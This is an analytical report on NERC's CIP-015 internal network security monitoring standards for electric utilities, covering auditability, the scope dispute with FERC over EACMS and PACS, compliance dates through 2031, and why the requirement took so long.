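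FERC's second objective was for utilities to detect unauthorized activity, connections, devices, protocols and software. FERC had added protocols at Electricity Canada's suggestion but kept software, which Electricity Canada wanted to remove. Part 1.1 lists only connections, devices and "network communications". The drafting team wrote in the April 5 edition of NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2024) that, in its opinion, these would include any network data related to software.

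In a February draft, NERC's *CIP-015-1* (2024), R1 covered "anomalous or unauthorized" activity. In April the team also deleted "or unauthorized" so that R1 would match the other requirements. But an intruder who uses a stolen password from the usual workstation at the usual time is unauthorized and may not be anomalous. A utility could meet R1 without detecting that intruder, even though detecting such intruders was part of FERC's objective.

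FERC also wanted the standard to cover awareness of industrial protocols. CIP-015-1 does not mention these protocols, although its technical rationale recommends software that can decode them. A utility could arguably comply using only flow records, which do not contain the commands sent over these protocols.

The third objective is for utilities to be able to identify anomalous activity "to a high level of confidence", with logs good enough to support an investigation. The quoted phrase does not appear in CIP-015-1, only in the technical rationale, which recommends detection methods that give analysts the data they need to reach that level of confidence.

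The data retention rule also became narrower. An earlier version called for keeping data in enough detail, and for long enough, to support the analysis. The final R2 covers only data about activity the utility itself has determined to be anomalous, and a note confirms that the utility can discard the rest.

This matters most when a utility misses an intruder. If the FBI called months later, as it did in Littleton, the utility might have no record of the intruder's traffic, and it would not have violated R2. The cost of storage is a good reason not to require utilities to keep full copies of their traffic, which also quickly lose their value, according to the technical rationale. But NERC could have required utilities to keep the much smaller flow records for a fixed period.

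FERC nevertheless concluded, in a single sentence of Order No. 907, that CIP-015-1 satisfied all three objectives for traffic inside the perimeter. That conclusion is easy to accept for R3, which closely follows FERC's wording on protecting evidence from attackers, but harder to accept for baselines and for logs that would support an investigation.

### Process, operation and effectiveness

An auditor might try to verify three different things about a utility's monitoring:

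- **Process:** the utility has written down how it will monitor its network.
- **Operation:** the sensors are running, and people are evaluating the alerts.
- **Effectiveness:** the monitoring would catch a capable intruder.

CIP-015-1 fully covers process. A utility's evidence for R1 must include every documented process, and an auditor can easily check whether each part is there.

The standard only partly covers whether the monitoring system is operating. The utility must also show that it has implemented its processes, and a log of alerts with analysts' notes would be good evidence of that. But the examples of evidence for Part 1.2 are alternatives, so a utility could instead offer a printout of its software settings. This would show that somebody had configured the system, but not that it was running all year.

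The drafting team deliberately did not require continuous monitoring. In the April 24 edition of NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2024), it wrote that it expected utilities to compare traffic with a baseline continuously, but did not want them to risk a violation when equipment failed or needed maintenance. The technical rationale gives other situations that the team thought should not be violations, such as turning off alerts during a turbine upgrade or briefly losing visibility when the software has too much traffic to analyze. These exceptions are reasonable, but CIP-015-1 sets no limit on how long a sensor can be off.

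CIP-015-1 also sets no deadline for looking at an alert under Part 1.3, whereas CIP-007 requires log reviews every two weeks. Microsoft had asked FERC to add an objective on staff and procedures. FERC agreed that utilities would need enough trained people to achieve the other three objectives, and so saw no need for a separate one. As a result, CIP-015-1 has no staffing requirement.

An auditor may also arrive too late to check an analyst's judgment. Utilities must keep evidence of compliance for three years, but they can delete the monitoring data once they finish acting on an alert. Two years later, the auditor might find a note dismissing an alert as harmless but not the traffic that would show whether the analyst was right.

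R3 is easier to check. The team reasoned that an attacker usually cannot alter traffic that a sensor has already copied, so the utility has to protect the copy. An auditor can ask who has permission to delete it, whether they need two-factor authentication, and whether the monitoring system is on a separate network. The technical rationale also suggests separating the monitoring system's logins from corporate ones. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over the corporate login server might be able to delete the evidence.

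CIP-015-1 does not require the monitoring to be effective. Its stated purpose is "to improve the probability of detecting anomalous or unauthorized network activity", but that purpose is not one of the enforceable requirements. The February draft of R1 had similar wording about increasing the probability of detection, which the drafting team removed in April.

A utility does not violate CIP-015-1 merely by missing an intrusion. It would violate the standard if it had never connected its sensors or if nobody had ever evaluated the alerts. If an analyst evaluated an alert and wrongly dismissed it, the utility would probably still be compliant, because it had a method for evaluating alerts and used it.

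This seems a sensible limit. Even good detectors miss some attacks, and treating every missed intrusion as a violation would discourage utilities from looking for old ones, since finding one would be evidence of their own violation.

### Two utilities with the same paperwork

Two hypothetical utilities, A and B, each have the control center from the earlier example, where a single switch connects the operator workstation, the data server and the firewall. They bought the same monitoring software and hired the same consultant, so their documents are identical. In its rationale, each utility explains that it chose the switch as the data feed because operators' most important commands pass through it. Each also has an alert log, an escalation procedure, a retention schedule and a list of people who can delete data.

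At A, the mirror port copies traffic from every other port on the switch. At B, the installer set it to copy only the port that leads to the firewall. B's sensor still receives plenty of traffic and raises alerts, but it monitors only traffic that crosses the network boundary. If an intruder opened a remote desktop session from the workstation to the data server, the sensor would not receive it.

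| Evidence | Utility A | Utility B | Must the utility have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale and procedures | Complete | Complete | Yes |
| Alert log with analysts' notes | Looks normal | Looks normal | No, it is one of several options |
| Mirror settings on the switch | All other ports | Firewall port only | No, but an auditor could ask for them |
| List of connections recorded in a day | Includes traffic between the workstation and the data server | Only traffic to and from the firewall | No |
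| Harmless test session from the workstation to the data server | Raises an alert | Raises no alert | No |

FERC noted in Order No. 907 that auditors rely on a utility's own documentation to determine compliance. An auditor who read only the documents in the first two rows would reach the same conclusion about both utilities.

The list of connections is probably the most useful evidence for the effort involved. Suppose the network's design shows 20 regular connections between machines inside the perimeter. If A's sensor recorded 19 of them in a day and B's recorded none, the auditor would have found the problem without sending anything over the control network.

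A test session takes more planning, because operators don't like unusual traffic on a live control network. But it also shows whether the software raises an alert and whether anybody responds, which was a problem in CISA's red-team exercise.

Passing one such test would not prove that A could catch a capable intruder who used legitimate accounts and tools. A full red-team exercise would be better evidence, but only about the methods the team tried.

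The regional bodies have begun to advise utilities on CIP-015-1. MRO recommends working through real attacks or holding tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident, to see which behavior the data feeds need to detect. It also suggests testing data collection when installing a new control system, and recording what data each network can supply in order to find gaps. A utility that followed this advice would probably discover B's mistake.

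MRO's advice is voluntary, however, and neither it nor the short summary Texas RE published in August 2025 explains how an auditor will judge a utility's choice of feeds. The first utilities do not have to comply until October 2028, which leaves time for more detailed guidance.

### Whether an auditor can reject the rationale

An auditor who discovered B's mirror setting would have a good case, because B has not implemented its own rationale. B chose the switch because of the commands that pass through it, but its sensor doesn't receive the commands that the workstation sends to the data server. Even if B had written that it chose the firewall port because attackers come from outside, the auditor could answer that R1 requires B to monitor the network inside the perimeter.

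A partial gap is harder to challenge. Suppose a third utility has 40 covered substations and monitors only the ten largest because it judges that the others matter less to the grid. The drafting team expected utilities to make such choices and to explain in the rationale why they left particular networks unmonitored. Its first draft included the phrase "100 percent coverage is not required". The team deleted the phrase after complaints that it was subjective, but did not add a minimum level of coverage.

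Under the technical rationale, utilities can set priorities by almost any method, including an analysis of risks, impacts or attackers' usual techniques, and can also consider cost. An auditor might think that 10 substations out of 40 is too few, but would have no criteria to point to.

The drafting team wrote that a documented rationale would help utilities with "audit defense". FERC wrote in Order No. 907 that utilities decide how to implement monitoring "subject to oversight by the compliance enforcement authority" (NERC or a regional body). So an auditor may question a rationale, and can object if it is missing, if the utility didn't follow it, or if it is unrelated to risk. A rationale that is merely weak will probably pass. The severity levels may make this more likely, because an auditor would have to treat a weak rationale as either full compliance or a high severity violation.

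This discretion resembles the self-granted exceptions that FERC objected to in Order No. 919. According to the technical rationale, some vendors have said their control systems do not support security monitoring. The drafting team gave utilities wide latitude in Part 1.1 instead of adding a "per system capability" exception for these systems. The team suggested alternatives, such as installing taps or collecting data from neighboring networks, and thought utilities with high or medium impact systems would be much more likely to choose options such as upgrading their hardware.

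CIP-015-1 also lacks the criteria and yearly reporting that FERC ordered for the exceptions in Order No. 919, so between audits nobody outside a utility would know how many of its networks are unmonitored.

### For and against objective-based wording

The drafting team left the method open because it concluded that it could not write detailed rules for every existing network and technology. Some small control networks, for example, connect directly to a firewall without a switch. If NERC required a sensor on a switch, the utility would have to add a switch, which could fail and disrupt the control system.

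The team also expected vendors to introduce new detection products, including ones that use AI, and did not want to dictate which ones utilities should buy. Standards are slow to change, so a rule that specified a technique could remain in force long after better techniques became available.

The flexibility also partly addresses NAGF's concern about segmentation, because a utility that divides its network can use its rationale to justify lighter monitoring of the low-risk segments.

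Prescriptive rules can also reward documentation. If NERC had required one sensor on every switch, utility B would have passed with the same badly configured mirror port.

Utilities also objected to objective-based wording because they could not tell in advance what they would have to do. In comments collected by NERC (2023), PNM, a utility in New Mexico, agreed that internal monitoring was important but found it unclear what "forward-looking, objective based" requirements would look like without specifics. The final text gives utilities considerable freedom, but they still cannot be sure how much monitoring an auditor will consider enough.

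The more serious objection is that such wording can reward good paperwork more than good monitoring. A utility that pays for better sensor placement may do no better in an audit than one that pays for a more persuasive rationale. Many utilities will want to catch intruders even without a rule, but a mandatory standard matters most for those that would otherwise do the minimum.

CIP-015-1 is also not fully objective-based, because it lets the utility choose its methods and most of the results they must achieve. R1 requires the utility to have methods for detecting and evaluating anomalous activity, but it does not specify how much of the network they must cover or how well they must work.

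NERC could have set a testable result without choosing a technology. For example, it could have required utilities to show that their feeds record 90 percent of the known connections inside each covered perimeter, or that their staff respond within a day to a set of harmless test events. Either rule would distinguish A from B and would work with a mirror port, a tap or a future product.

Both rules would have drawbacks. A utility with poor records of its own network could score well on coverage by leaving connections off the list. Test events could disrupt old equipment, and utilities might tune their software to detect those events and little else. NERC would also have to update the events as attackers changed their methods.

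NERC does not seem to be moving in this direction. FERC confirmed in Order No. 907 that extending monitoring beyond the perimeter would not require changing the risk-based approach in Part 1.1. R1 in NERC's (2025) draft of CIP-015-2 still relied on documented processes.

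## How far the monitored zone extends

CIP-015-1 requires monitoring only inside the electronic security perimeter. In Order No. 887, FERC had asked for monitoring throughout the "CIP-networked environment" but did not define the term. NERC took it to mean the inside of the perimeter, and in June 2025 FERC ruled that this reading was too narrow.

### How NERC arrived at the narrow reading

NERC's drafting team started with a wider zone. Its first text, in December 2023, included some traffic from EACMS and PACS outside the perimeter. After reading utilities' comments, the team unanimously dropped it. NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision* (2025) gives the main reasons:

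- Order No. 887 did not define the term or explicitly mention EACMS and PACS outside the perimeter.
- Utilities overwhelmingly read the order as leaving those systems out.
- CIP-005 already required a check for malicious communications at the access points.
- Monitoring inside the perimeter would do the most for reliability, and there might be cheaper ways to protect the systems outside.

The point about CIP-005 is weak because that check applies only at control centers and would probably not flag a login that the utility's own authentication server had approved.

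NERC's better argument came from the text of Order No. 887, which described internal monitoring as something a utility applies in a trust zone, "such as an electronic security perimeter". FERC replied in its September 2024 proposal that it had deliberately chosen a broader term. NERC's reading was reasonable, and FERC could have avoided the dispute by defining the term in 2023. But FERC was right about the security problem, as the example network shows.

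### The three kinds of network segment

In Order No. 907, FERC said that the CIP-networked environment consists of the systems inside the perimeter and "one or more" of three kinds of network segment outside it, rather than a utility's whole network. To illustrate these segments, suppose the example utility also has a badge server, which controls the control center's doors, and a standby copy of its authentication server. All three servers are outside the firewall.

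| Kind of segment | In the example network |
|---|---|
| Connected to EACMS and PACS | The link between the authentication server and the firewall |
| Between EACMS and PACS | The link over which the badge server checks staff accounts with the authentication server |
| Internal to EACMS or PACS | The link between the authentication server and its standby copy, or between the badge server and the panels that operate the doors |

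Suppose an intruder on the utility's office network takes control of the authentication server and creates an account with access to the control center. The intruder logs in from an office computer. The firewall checks the login with the authentication server, the server approves it, and the firewall lets the session through to the operator workstation. At the access point, the session looks like an employee working remotely.

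| Traffic | Covered by CIP-015-1? | Covered by CIP-015-2? |
|---|---|---|
| An office computer connects to the authentication server | No | No |
| The authentication server tries to log in to the badge server | No | Yes |
| The authentication server tells the firewall to accept the login | No | Yes |
| The operator workstation contacts the data server | Yes | Yes |

Under CIP-015-1, the utility's first required chance to notice the intruder comes after the intruder has reached the workstation. The wider zone in CIP-015-2 gives the utility an earlier chance only if the intruder uses the authentication server to explore other covered systems, because the message that approves the login would look normal. The intruder's first connection, from the office computer, is outside even the wider zone.

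### Shared network segments

That last exclusion comes from a clarification FERC issued in August 2025. EACMS and PACS often share a network with ordinary office computers. The text of FERC's Order No. 907 covered segments connected to these systems, which could mean everything on a shared network, but its diagram showed only the paths between systems that the CIP standards cover. NERC asked FERC which it meant in its *Request for Clarification of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025). Three trade associations, APPA, EEI and NRECA, filed their *Request for Clarification on INSM* (2025) on the same day.

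FERC chose the narrower option in Order No. 907-A. Equipment outside the CIP standards is out of scope even when it shares a segment with EACMS or PACS, according to Miller's *CIP-015 Clarified*. FERC also turned down the industry's request for a technical conference, RTO Insider reported in *FERC Responds to ERO's INSM Clarification Filing*.

The clarification made the wider zone much cheaper to monitor. NERC's drafting team told utilities that the extra cost would not significantly exceed what they were already spending on internal monitoring. But the clarification excluded from required monitoring the traffic most likely to show an intruder arriving from the office network. A sensor on a shared segment would often copy that traffic anyway, and a careful utility would analyze it, but an auditor could not require the utility to do so.

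Utilities raised other concerns in the summer of 2025, when NERC asked for comments on the scope of the new standard. NextEra thought utilities might have to build a dedicated network for EACMS and PACS to keep irrelevant traffic out of their monitoring. Hydro One, a Canadian utility, said a monitoring boundary around these systems would amount to another electronic security perimeter, which utilities would have to define and track.

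Some commenters argued that FERC was fixing the wrong problem. The CIP standards do not seem to require basic network protections around EACMS and PACS, and these commenters considered this a much larger gap than the lack of monitoring, because monitoring cannot block an attack. The drafting team accepted that this might be a gap but said Order No. 907 did not address it.

The commenters had a good point. A utility could comply with CIP-015-2 while its authentication server sat on an office network where any employee's computer could contact it, although CIP-007 requires some protection on each device, such as logging. Moving the server behind its own firewall might do more to stop an intruder than a sensor would, but the utility would still need a way to notice one who got past the firewall.

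### The trade associations' case against a wider zone

Five organizations commented on FERC's 2024 proposal. NERC now supported the extension it had left out of its own standard, and only a coalition of five trade associations opposed it. The coalition said that utilities had limited budgets, equipment and staff, and should use them for the most critical networks, which were inside the perimeter.

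The coalition also argued that some EACMS matter more than others. Unlike an authentication server, a server that only collects and analyzes security logs cannot approve a login, so the coalition wanted NERC to be free to leave such systems out.

FERC replied that a log server contains information about how the utility controls access, which an intruder could use to prepare an attack. FERC considered the risk high even though the intruder would need to take at least one more step. FERC's argument justifies monitoring log servers, but it does not show that they are as dangerous as authentication servers. Utilities may still treat the two differently in practice, since they could write a risk-based rationale for giving log servers less attention.

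The coalition's more practical objection was that networks outside the perimeter carry different kinds of traffic, so utilities might need additional monitoring tools, which would produce more false alarms and tire out analysts. FERC answered that utilities could reduce false alarms by setting alert thresholds and using baselines. That would help, but it is likely to make utilities miss more attacks outside the perimeter than inside it, because traffic outside is usually less regular.

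FERC said the coalition had given no evidence that the extension would be expensive and inefficient. FERC believed the benefits would outweigh the costs, but it gave no estimate of the equipment costs either. Its only figures were for paperwork under CIP-015-1, which it estimated would take 400 utilities and other companies 340 hours each per year for the first three years, or 136,000 hours a year in total.

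Finally, the coalition asked FERC to wait. It wanted NERC to study, after utilities had implemented CIP-015-1, whether attackers were targeting EACMS and PACS in ways that could affect the grid. FERC called the threat "well-established" and declined. It cited three pieces of evidence:

- Volt Typhoon had extracted a database of accounts from victims' login systems, which gave it control of their networks and could have let it disrupt substations.
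- In 2024, CISA warned that attackers were exploiting flaws in remote-access products of a kind that utilities use as EACMS.
- NERC's report on cyber incidents in 2024 included three that involved the high-voltage grid, and two of those were attempts to compromise EACMS outside the perimeter.

Three incidents are too few to show how common such attacks are, and the two that FERC cited were only attempts. But CISA's red team had also used an organization's login system to move through its network, and Littleton's intruders had entered through a firewall. The evidence was enough to show that attackers target these systems. FERC did not compare monitoring with other ways of protecting them, and a study might have been more useful for that.

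FERC also cited a NIST estimate that more than 75 percent of network traffic now moves between servers rather than across a boundary. That figure comes from a guide to business networks, so it is weak evidence about traffic involving a utility's EACMS and PACS.

### CIP-015-2 and shared cyber infrastructure

NERC's drafting team published its revision in November 2025, and the final ballot passed on March 5, 2026, according to Nozomi Networks' *Get Ready*. NERC filed the standard in June, and FERC approved it on August 10 in a two-page letter, described in Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*. The trade associations had opposed the extension less than two years earlier, but nobody protested this time, probably in part because the standard excluded office equipment.

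CIP-015-1 had defined its scope by the perimeter. In the December 2025 draft of CIP-015-2, NERC replaced this with a list of systems:

- high impact BES Cyber Systems, and medium impact ones with external routable connectivity (ERC)
- the EACMS and PACS associated with them
- other machines inside the same perimeters, which NERC calls protected cyber assets
- shared cyber infrastructure that supports any of the above

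The drafting team added shared cyber infrastructure, which FERC had not asked for, so that the standard would cover every relevant category of equipment that will exist when it takes effect, according to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*.

The shared cyber infrastructure category exists because one physical server can run several virtual machines, each behaving like a separate computer. If all of them belong to the same kind of system, the physical server counts as part of that system. But if the example utility ran its authentication server and an office application on the same physical server, the hardware would be shared cyber infrastructure. The utility would have to monitor traffic between the authentication server and the hardware hosting it, but not between the authentication server and the office application.

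Including the hardware makes sense, because someone who controls it can usually control every virtual machine on it. Virtual machines on the same hardware can also exchange messages that never reach a physical switch, so a sensor attached to the switch would miss them.

The utility still chooses where to put its sensors. For physical access control systems (PACS), the drafting team wanted traffic between a PACS controller and any other covered system to be monitored at some point along its route, but did not specify where.

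### The compliance dates

The schedule starts with control centers, where a successful attack could affect the widest area, and leaves more scattered sites such as substations until later.

| Date | What utilities must monitor from then on | Standard in force |
|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2028 | Inside the perimeters of high impact systems, and of medium impact systems with ERC, at control centers and backup control centers | CIP-015-1 |
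| October 1, 2029 | The EACMS, PACS and supporting shared infrastructure associated with those systems | CIP-015-2, which replaces CIP-015-1 |
| October 1, 2030 | Inside the perimeters of all other medium impact systems with ERC, such as those at substations, and their supporting shared infrastructure | CIP-015-2 |
| October 1, 2031 | The EACMS, PACS and supporting shared infrastructure associated with those other systems | CIP-015-2 |

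These dates apply where FERC has jurisdiction and follow from NERC's implementation plans. FERC's approval of CIP-015-1 took effect on September 2, 2025. Texas RE calculates the first deadline by adding 36 months to that date and moving to the start of the next calendar quarter. Sites other than control centers get another 24 months, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*.

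The plan for CIP-015-2 uses the later of two dates: October 1, 2029, which is 12 months after CIP-015-1 takes effect, or October 1, 2027, which is the start of the first quarter beginning at least 12 months after FERC approved CIP-015-2. The 2029 date applies, so FERC's approval in August 2026 did not move the schedule. Ampyx Cyber notes that some companies misread the 2030 deadline as a one-year extension, when it was already in the plan for CIP-015-1.

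In the example network, the utility must monitor traffic between the operator workstation and the data server from 2028, and must monitor its authentication server from 2029. It does not have to monitor traffic between the substation's breaker controllers until 2030. An attack like the one in Ukraine in 2016, which targeted a single substation, could therefore happen in a network that no utility yet has to monitor.

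### The systems left out

FERC estimated in Order No. 907 that about 1,636 US organizations must comply with the CIP standards, but only about 400 would have more paperwork under CIP-015-1. Most of the rest presumably own only low impact systems or medium impact systems without ERC, which the monitoring standards do not cover.

Order No. 887 had required NERC to study whether to extend internal network monitoring to low impact systems and to medium impact systems without external routable connectivity. In May 2023, NERC sent a mandatory survey to utilities and other grid companies and gave them 60 days to answer. NERC asked how many of their sites had each kind of system, whether the networks there used internet protocol or serial connections, and how many low impact systems already had some network-based detection of malicious code. Respondents also rated six possible obstacles to internal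 monitoring from 1 to 5.

Some of the 1,417 reporting entities opted out because they had no systems under the CIP standards. NERC removed the counts of sites and nearly all the other results from the public version, saying they could help someone plan an attack. The public therefore cannot check how many substations and power plants the rule leaves out, or which obstacles utilities rated highest.

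NERC's public analysis of the risk concluded that the loss of one low impact system would not normally affect the wider grid, but that an attack on many at once could do as much damage as the loss of a medium or high impact system. A large company is an attractive target because it may use the same equipment and settings at hundreds of sites. NERC also cited an earlier finding that more than half of power generation sites allowed outside companies, such as equipment vendors, to connect electronically.

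A later reported attack has made this concern more credible. Dragos reports that in December 2025 a group it calls ELECTRUM, which it also blames for Ukraine's 2016 outage, targeted wind and solar sites in Europe. Dragos describes this as the first large coordinated attack on distributed energy resources. In the US, many similar sites would be classed as low impact under the CIP standards or fall outside them.

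NERC was less worried about medium impact systems without ERC. They face the same kinds of threat, but it is hard for an intruder to reach them from outside or for malicious code on them to contact its operator. They must also meet requirements that low impact systems do not, including having a defined perimeter. An infected laptop that a contractor plugs in at the site would still be a danger.

### Why NERC wanted lists and boundaries first

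NERC called internal monitoring the most effective solution currently available, but recommended against requiring it at these sites yet. It proposed a phased plan that would first require three things for low impact systems:

- an inventory of their devices
- documented networks that are divided into zones and have points where a utility can analyze traffic
- strong multifactor authentication for people who log in remotely

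The survey cited the lack of a "discrete list" of low impact systems, and of defined perimeters around them, as an example of the compliance burden. This would also be a problem for an auditor at a low impact site, who would have nothing to compare a sensor's records with and could not tell whether the utility had left out a whole network.

NERC similarly wrote that a monitoring system could be anything from "sub-optimal to dysfunctional" without good knowledge of the network and the devices on it. A utility therefore has to draw some kind of boundary before it can monitor what is inside.

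Another obstacle raised in the survey was that monitoring might require more ERC, which would give attackers more ways in. Idaho Power warned that utilities might add connections to comply. If the example substation had only a serial link to the control center, a sensor there could record traffic but could not easily send alerts to an analyst elsewhere. Adding a network connection would be the simplest solution, but it would end the isolation that had protected the substation.

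The warning is a good reason to be careful about extending the rule, but it does not rule out monitoring. NERC noted that FERC did not intend its order to make anyone add External Routable Connectivity (ERC). Staff could collect recordings during site visits, although they would find an intruder later than they would with a live connection. A utility could also use a link that only sends data out, which would not count as ERC because NERC defines ERC as a two-way connection.

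The current limit can also give utilities a reason to keep old equipment. A utility that replaces an old serial link with a modern network connection has to buy sensors to meet the monitoring requirement, which it could avoid by keeping the old link. NERC warned that requiring monitoring at low impact sites too early might discourage modernization, and it wanted future rules to avoid rewarding companies for keeping outdated equipment.

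NERC considered intrusion detection at the boundary as an interim measure. It would be cheap because one device could inspect traffic to and from several systems, but it would miss attacks that stay inside the boundary. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved a version of CIP-003 that takes this approach for low impact systems and also requires authentication of remote users. These systems are therefore getting the kind of boundary inspection that version 5 required at control centers a decade earlier.

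### A perimeter defined by protection

The definition of the perimeter is also changing. The current definition, a logical border around a network, suits separate machines connected by cables but is harder to apply when a control system and an office application run on the same hardware. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) describes the older standards as largely physical and device-based.

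In Order No. 919, FERC approved 11 revised standards, four new definitions and 18 modified ones. *Securing Tomorrow's Grid*, a commentary on the 2025 proposal that led to the order, explains that the language changes from systems "inside" a perimeter to systems "protected by" one. The controls on communication with a system then matter more than its location on the network. Two virtual machines on the same server could have different protections, and a utility could apply rules to each separately.

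This is closer to zero trust, but a utility can still put many machines behind one firewall and let them communicate freely.

The changes take effect on July 1, 2028, the start of the first calendar quarter to begin at least 24 months after May 26, 2026. The new definitions will therefore be in force three months before the first monitoring deadline. Dragos also gives July 1, but Troutman Energy Report, which cites the same 24-month rule, gives April 1, 2028, which is too early under that rule.

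More flexible perimeters could also shrink the monitored zone. The December 2025 draft of CIP-015-2 excluded traffic between separate perimeters from internal monitoring. If the example utility gave the workstation and the data server a perimeter each, its internal monitoring would no longer have to cover the traffic between them, though R1.5 would still require inspection at the access points. R1.5 does not apply at medium impact substations, so a utility that put each breaker controller there in its own perimeter would have to restrict the traffic between the controllers but would not have to inspect or monitor it.

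## Why the requirement came so late

"Assume breach" was a mainstream idea by the end of 2010, but the first utilities don't have to monitor their internal traffic until October 2028, nearly 18 years later. FERC first proposed a rule 11 years into that period.

### How long each stage took

| Stage | Start and end | Length | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any proposal | End of 2010 to January 20, 2022 | 133 months | 62% |
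| From FERC's proposal to its order | January 20, 2022 to January 19, 2023 | 12 months | 6% |
| Drafting, voting and filing by NERC | January 19, 2023 to June 24, 2024 | 17 months | 8% |
| FERC's review | June 24, 2024 to June 2025 | 12 months | 6% |
| From approval to the first compliance date | June 2025 to October 1, 2028 | 39 months | 18% |

If the count starts at the end of 2013 to allow for the older equipment on control networks, the first stage shrinks to 97 months but is still 55 percent of the total.

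Before the proposal, the industry had no draft to vote on and FERC had no filing to review. FERC could have ordered a monitoring standard at any time, and anyone could have asked NERC to write one. Procedure can explain much of the 80 months after the proposal, but it can explain the earlier years only if people held back because they expected a proposal to fail.

Utilities did not have to inspect traffic at their control centers' access points until July 2016. A regulator might reasonably have waited for that before asking for more, which may explain some of the early delay but not the five and a half years that followed.

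FERC might have reviewed CIP-015-1 faster. It proposed to approve the standard in September 2024, three months after NERC filed it, and no commenter opposed approval. The final order, which also settled the dispute over systems outside the perimeter, came nine months later (FERC, 2025). FERC approved CIP-015-2, which nobody protested, within about two months of its filing. Had it approved CIP-015-1 as quickly, the 36-month implementation period would have started about ten months earlier, although FERC might have examined a completely new standard more closely in any case.

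### Drafting by industry ballot

Industry voting took little time, so it does not appear to have been the main cause of the delay. If it had been, most of the lost time would fall between FERC's order and NERC's filing. The text did get narrower, as would be expected if voters had objected to it.

NERC's drafting team posted its first text on December 14, 2023, and the ballot closed on January 17, 2024. Only 15.42 percent of the weighted vote was in favor, and approval required two thirds, according to NERC's *Project 2023-03 Internal Network Security Monitoring (INSM)* (2024). NERC received 75 sets of comments from about 116 companies. The team met two weeks later and decided to write a separate standard, CIP-015-1, instead of adding to CIP-007.

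By then, FERC's deadline of July 9, 2024 was less than six months away. A NERC committee had agreed in August 2023 to cut the usual 45-day comment period to as few as 20 days for later drafts, and after the failed ballot, NERC asked the committee to allow as few as ten. The next two drafts were open for 21 and 13 days, and the final one for seven.

The standard passed with 76.57 percent approval on 256 votes, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standards* (2024) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator. Approval had risen 61 points in less than four months. NERC had asked FERC not to set a deadline, but a deadline can evidently speed up the ballot process.

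The votes also delayed the requirement indirectly. To win them, the drafting team dropped the EACMS and PACS outside the perimeter, and it told commenters who doubted the standard's cost-effectiveness that this would reduce the expense. FERC then ordered NERC to put these systems back. Utilities now have to start monitoring them in 2029 and 2031, a year after the networks they help protect. The first draft had the same 36- and 60-month compliance periods as the final standard, so if FERC had approved it on the same date, utilities would have had to start monitoring the outside traffic it covered in 2028 and 2030.

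Once FERC had settled the scope, the second standard won 87.33 percent on 251 votes, according to IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standards* (2026).

The first ballot result also suggests why NERC did not act on its own before 2022. If a draft got only 15 percent approval when a federal order required NERC to write one, a proposal made without an order would probably have done no better. Anyone who understood the industry could have predicted that. But voters rejected a particular draft, and most of the organizations that commented to FERC in 2022 supported some form of internal monitoring. FERC also doesn't need a favorable vote to issue an order, so the ballot cannot explain why FERC waited.

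### Monitoring tools and early adopters

By 2022 there was little sign that early adopters were few or that utilities had told FERC the technology was not ready. A shortage of workable products would have led to both.

The best evidence that internal monitoring was practical before it was required comes from Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility. It told FERC that it had "independently concluded" that internal monitoring was worth the investment, and had installed it for most of its high and medium impact systems. Its experience shows that at least one utility could buy the equipment, run it on control networks and justify the cost to its managers. FERC's summary does not give the installation date or price, and one large utility may not be typical.

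Federal agencies were also promoting the technology before FERC proposed to require it. In September 2020, the Department of Energy awarded $6 million to the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association to develop Essence, a monitoring tool. The department then began an initiative to improve how utilities detect and respond to attacks on control systems. In July 2021, a presidential memorandum set up a similar program for critical infrastructure, starting with a pilot among electric utilities. FERC described participation as wide and noted that it included vendors whose products already had internal monitoring.

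Tools were probably a bigger obstacle in the early 2010s. The general method was already in textbooks. FERC's description of collection, detection and analysis cites one from November 2013, the month FERC approved version 5. But general tools could not necessarily decode the protocols that grid equipment uses. Tim Conway, who commented on the 2022 proposal as an individual, told FERC that sensors had to be able to interpret industrial protocols to be "meaningful or useful".

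The $6 million award also suggests that in 2020 the government still saw room to improve the tools, at least for small utilities. None of the comments to FERC establishes when products for control networks became good enough for a mandatory rule.

Equipment supply remained a concern after the technology worked. NERC's *Implementation Plan* for CIP-015-1 cites a "relatively small vendor marketplace" as one reason for giving utilities three years. A forum of utilities in the MRO region had warned FERC that companies would all try to buy the same equipment at once, raising prices. The mandate therefore helps create the shortage NERC used to justify the long schedule. A phased start from 2013 or 2016 would have spread out the purchases.

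### Cost and staffing

FERC's only estimate of the burden of CIP-015-1 is 340 hours of paperwork a year at each of 400 companies, a figure from a filing with the White House budget office. FERC allowed 40 hours for describing the monitoring process and 60 hours for each of five other sets of documents, such as those on data feeds and data retention.

FERC priced the work at $97 an hour, the rounded average of what it costs to employ a lawyer, an electrical engineer and an office worker. That comes to $32,980 per company and $13,192,000 a year in total for 400 companies. The same filing refers elsewhere to 714 affected companies, about 400 of them small, so the number of companies is uncertain.

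In its Paperwork Reduction Act filing, FERC entered zero for equipment, start-up costs, maintenance and services. The filing estimates paperwork, but it also asserts that there are "no start-up or other non-labor costs", which cannot be true of a standard that will require many utilities to buy sensors and storage.

Staffing could cost much more than paperwork. Keeping one analyst on duty day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, which would cost a utility about $695,000 at the $79.31 an hour that FERC used for an engineer. That is 21 times the official paperwork estimate. CIP-015-1 doesn't require anyone to be on duty at night, and a small utility could share an analyst with others, but the official estimate is still a poor guide to the cost of monitoring well.

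The commenters did not fill the gap. FERC reported no dollar figures from them in Order No. 887, and it noted that the MRO forum had warned of higher costs without estimating them. What they did give FERC was estimates of time, which ranged from two to ten years depending on the systems included:

- **Microsoft** suggested at least two years. Utilities would have to budget for the work and then wait for a shutdown, which happens every 12 to 18 months, to change their networks.
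- **The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA)**, a federal agency that sells hydropower in the Northwest, and the MRO forum both wanted at least three to five years for high and medium impact systems.
- **The OT Coalition**, a group that promotes security for industrial equipment, suggested phasing in monitoring at low impact sites over about five years, starting with the larger companies.

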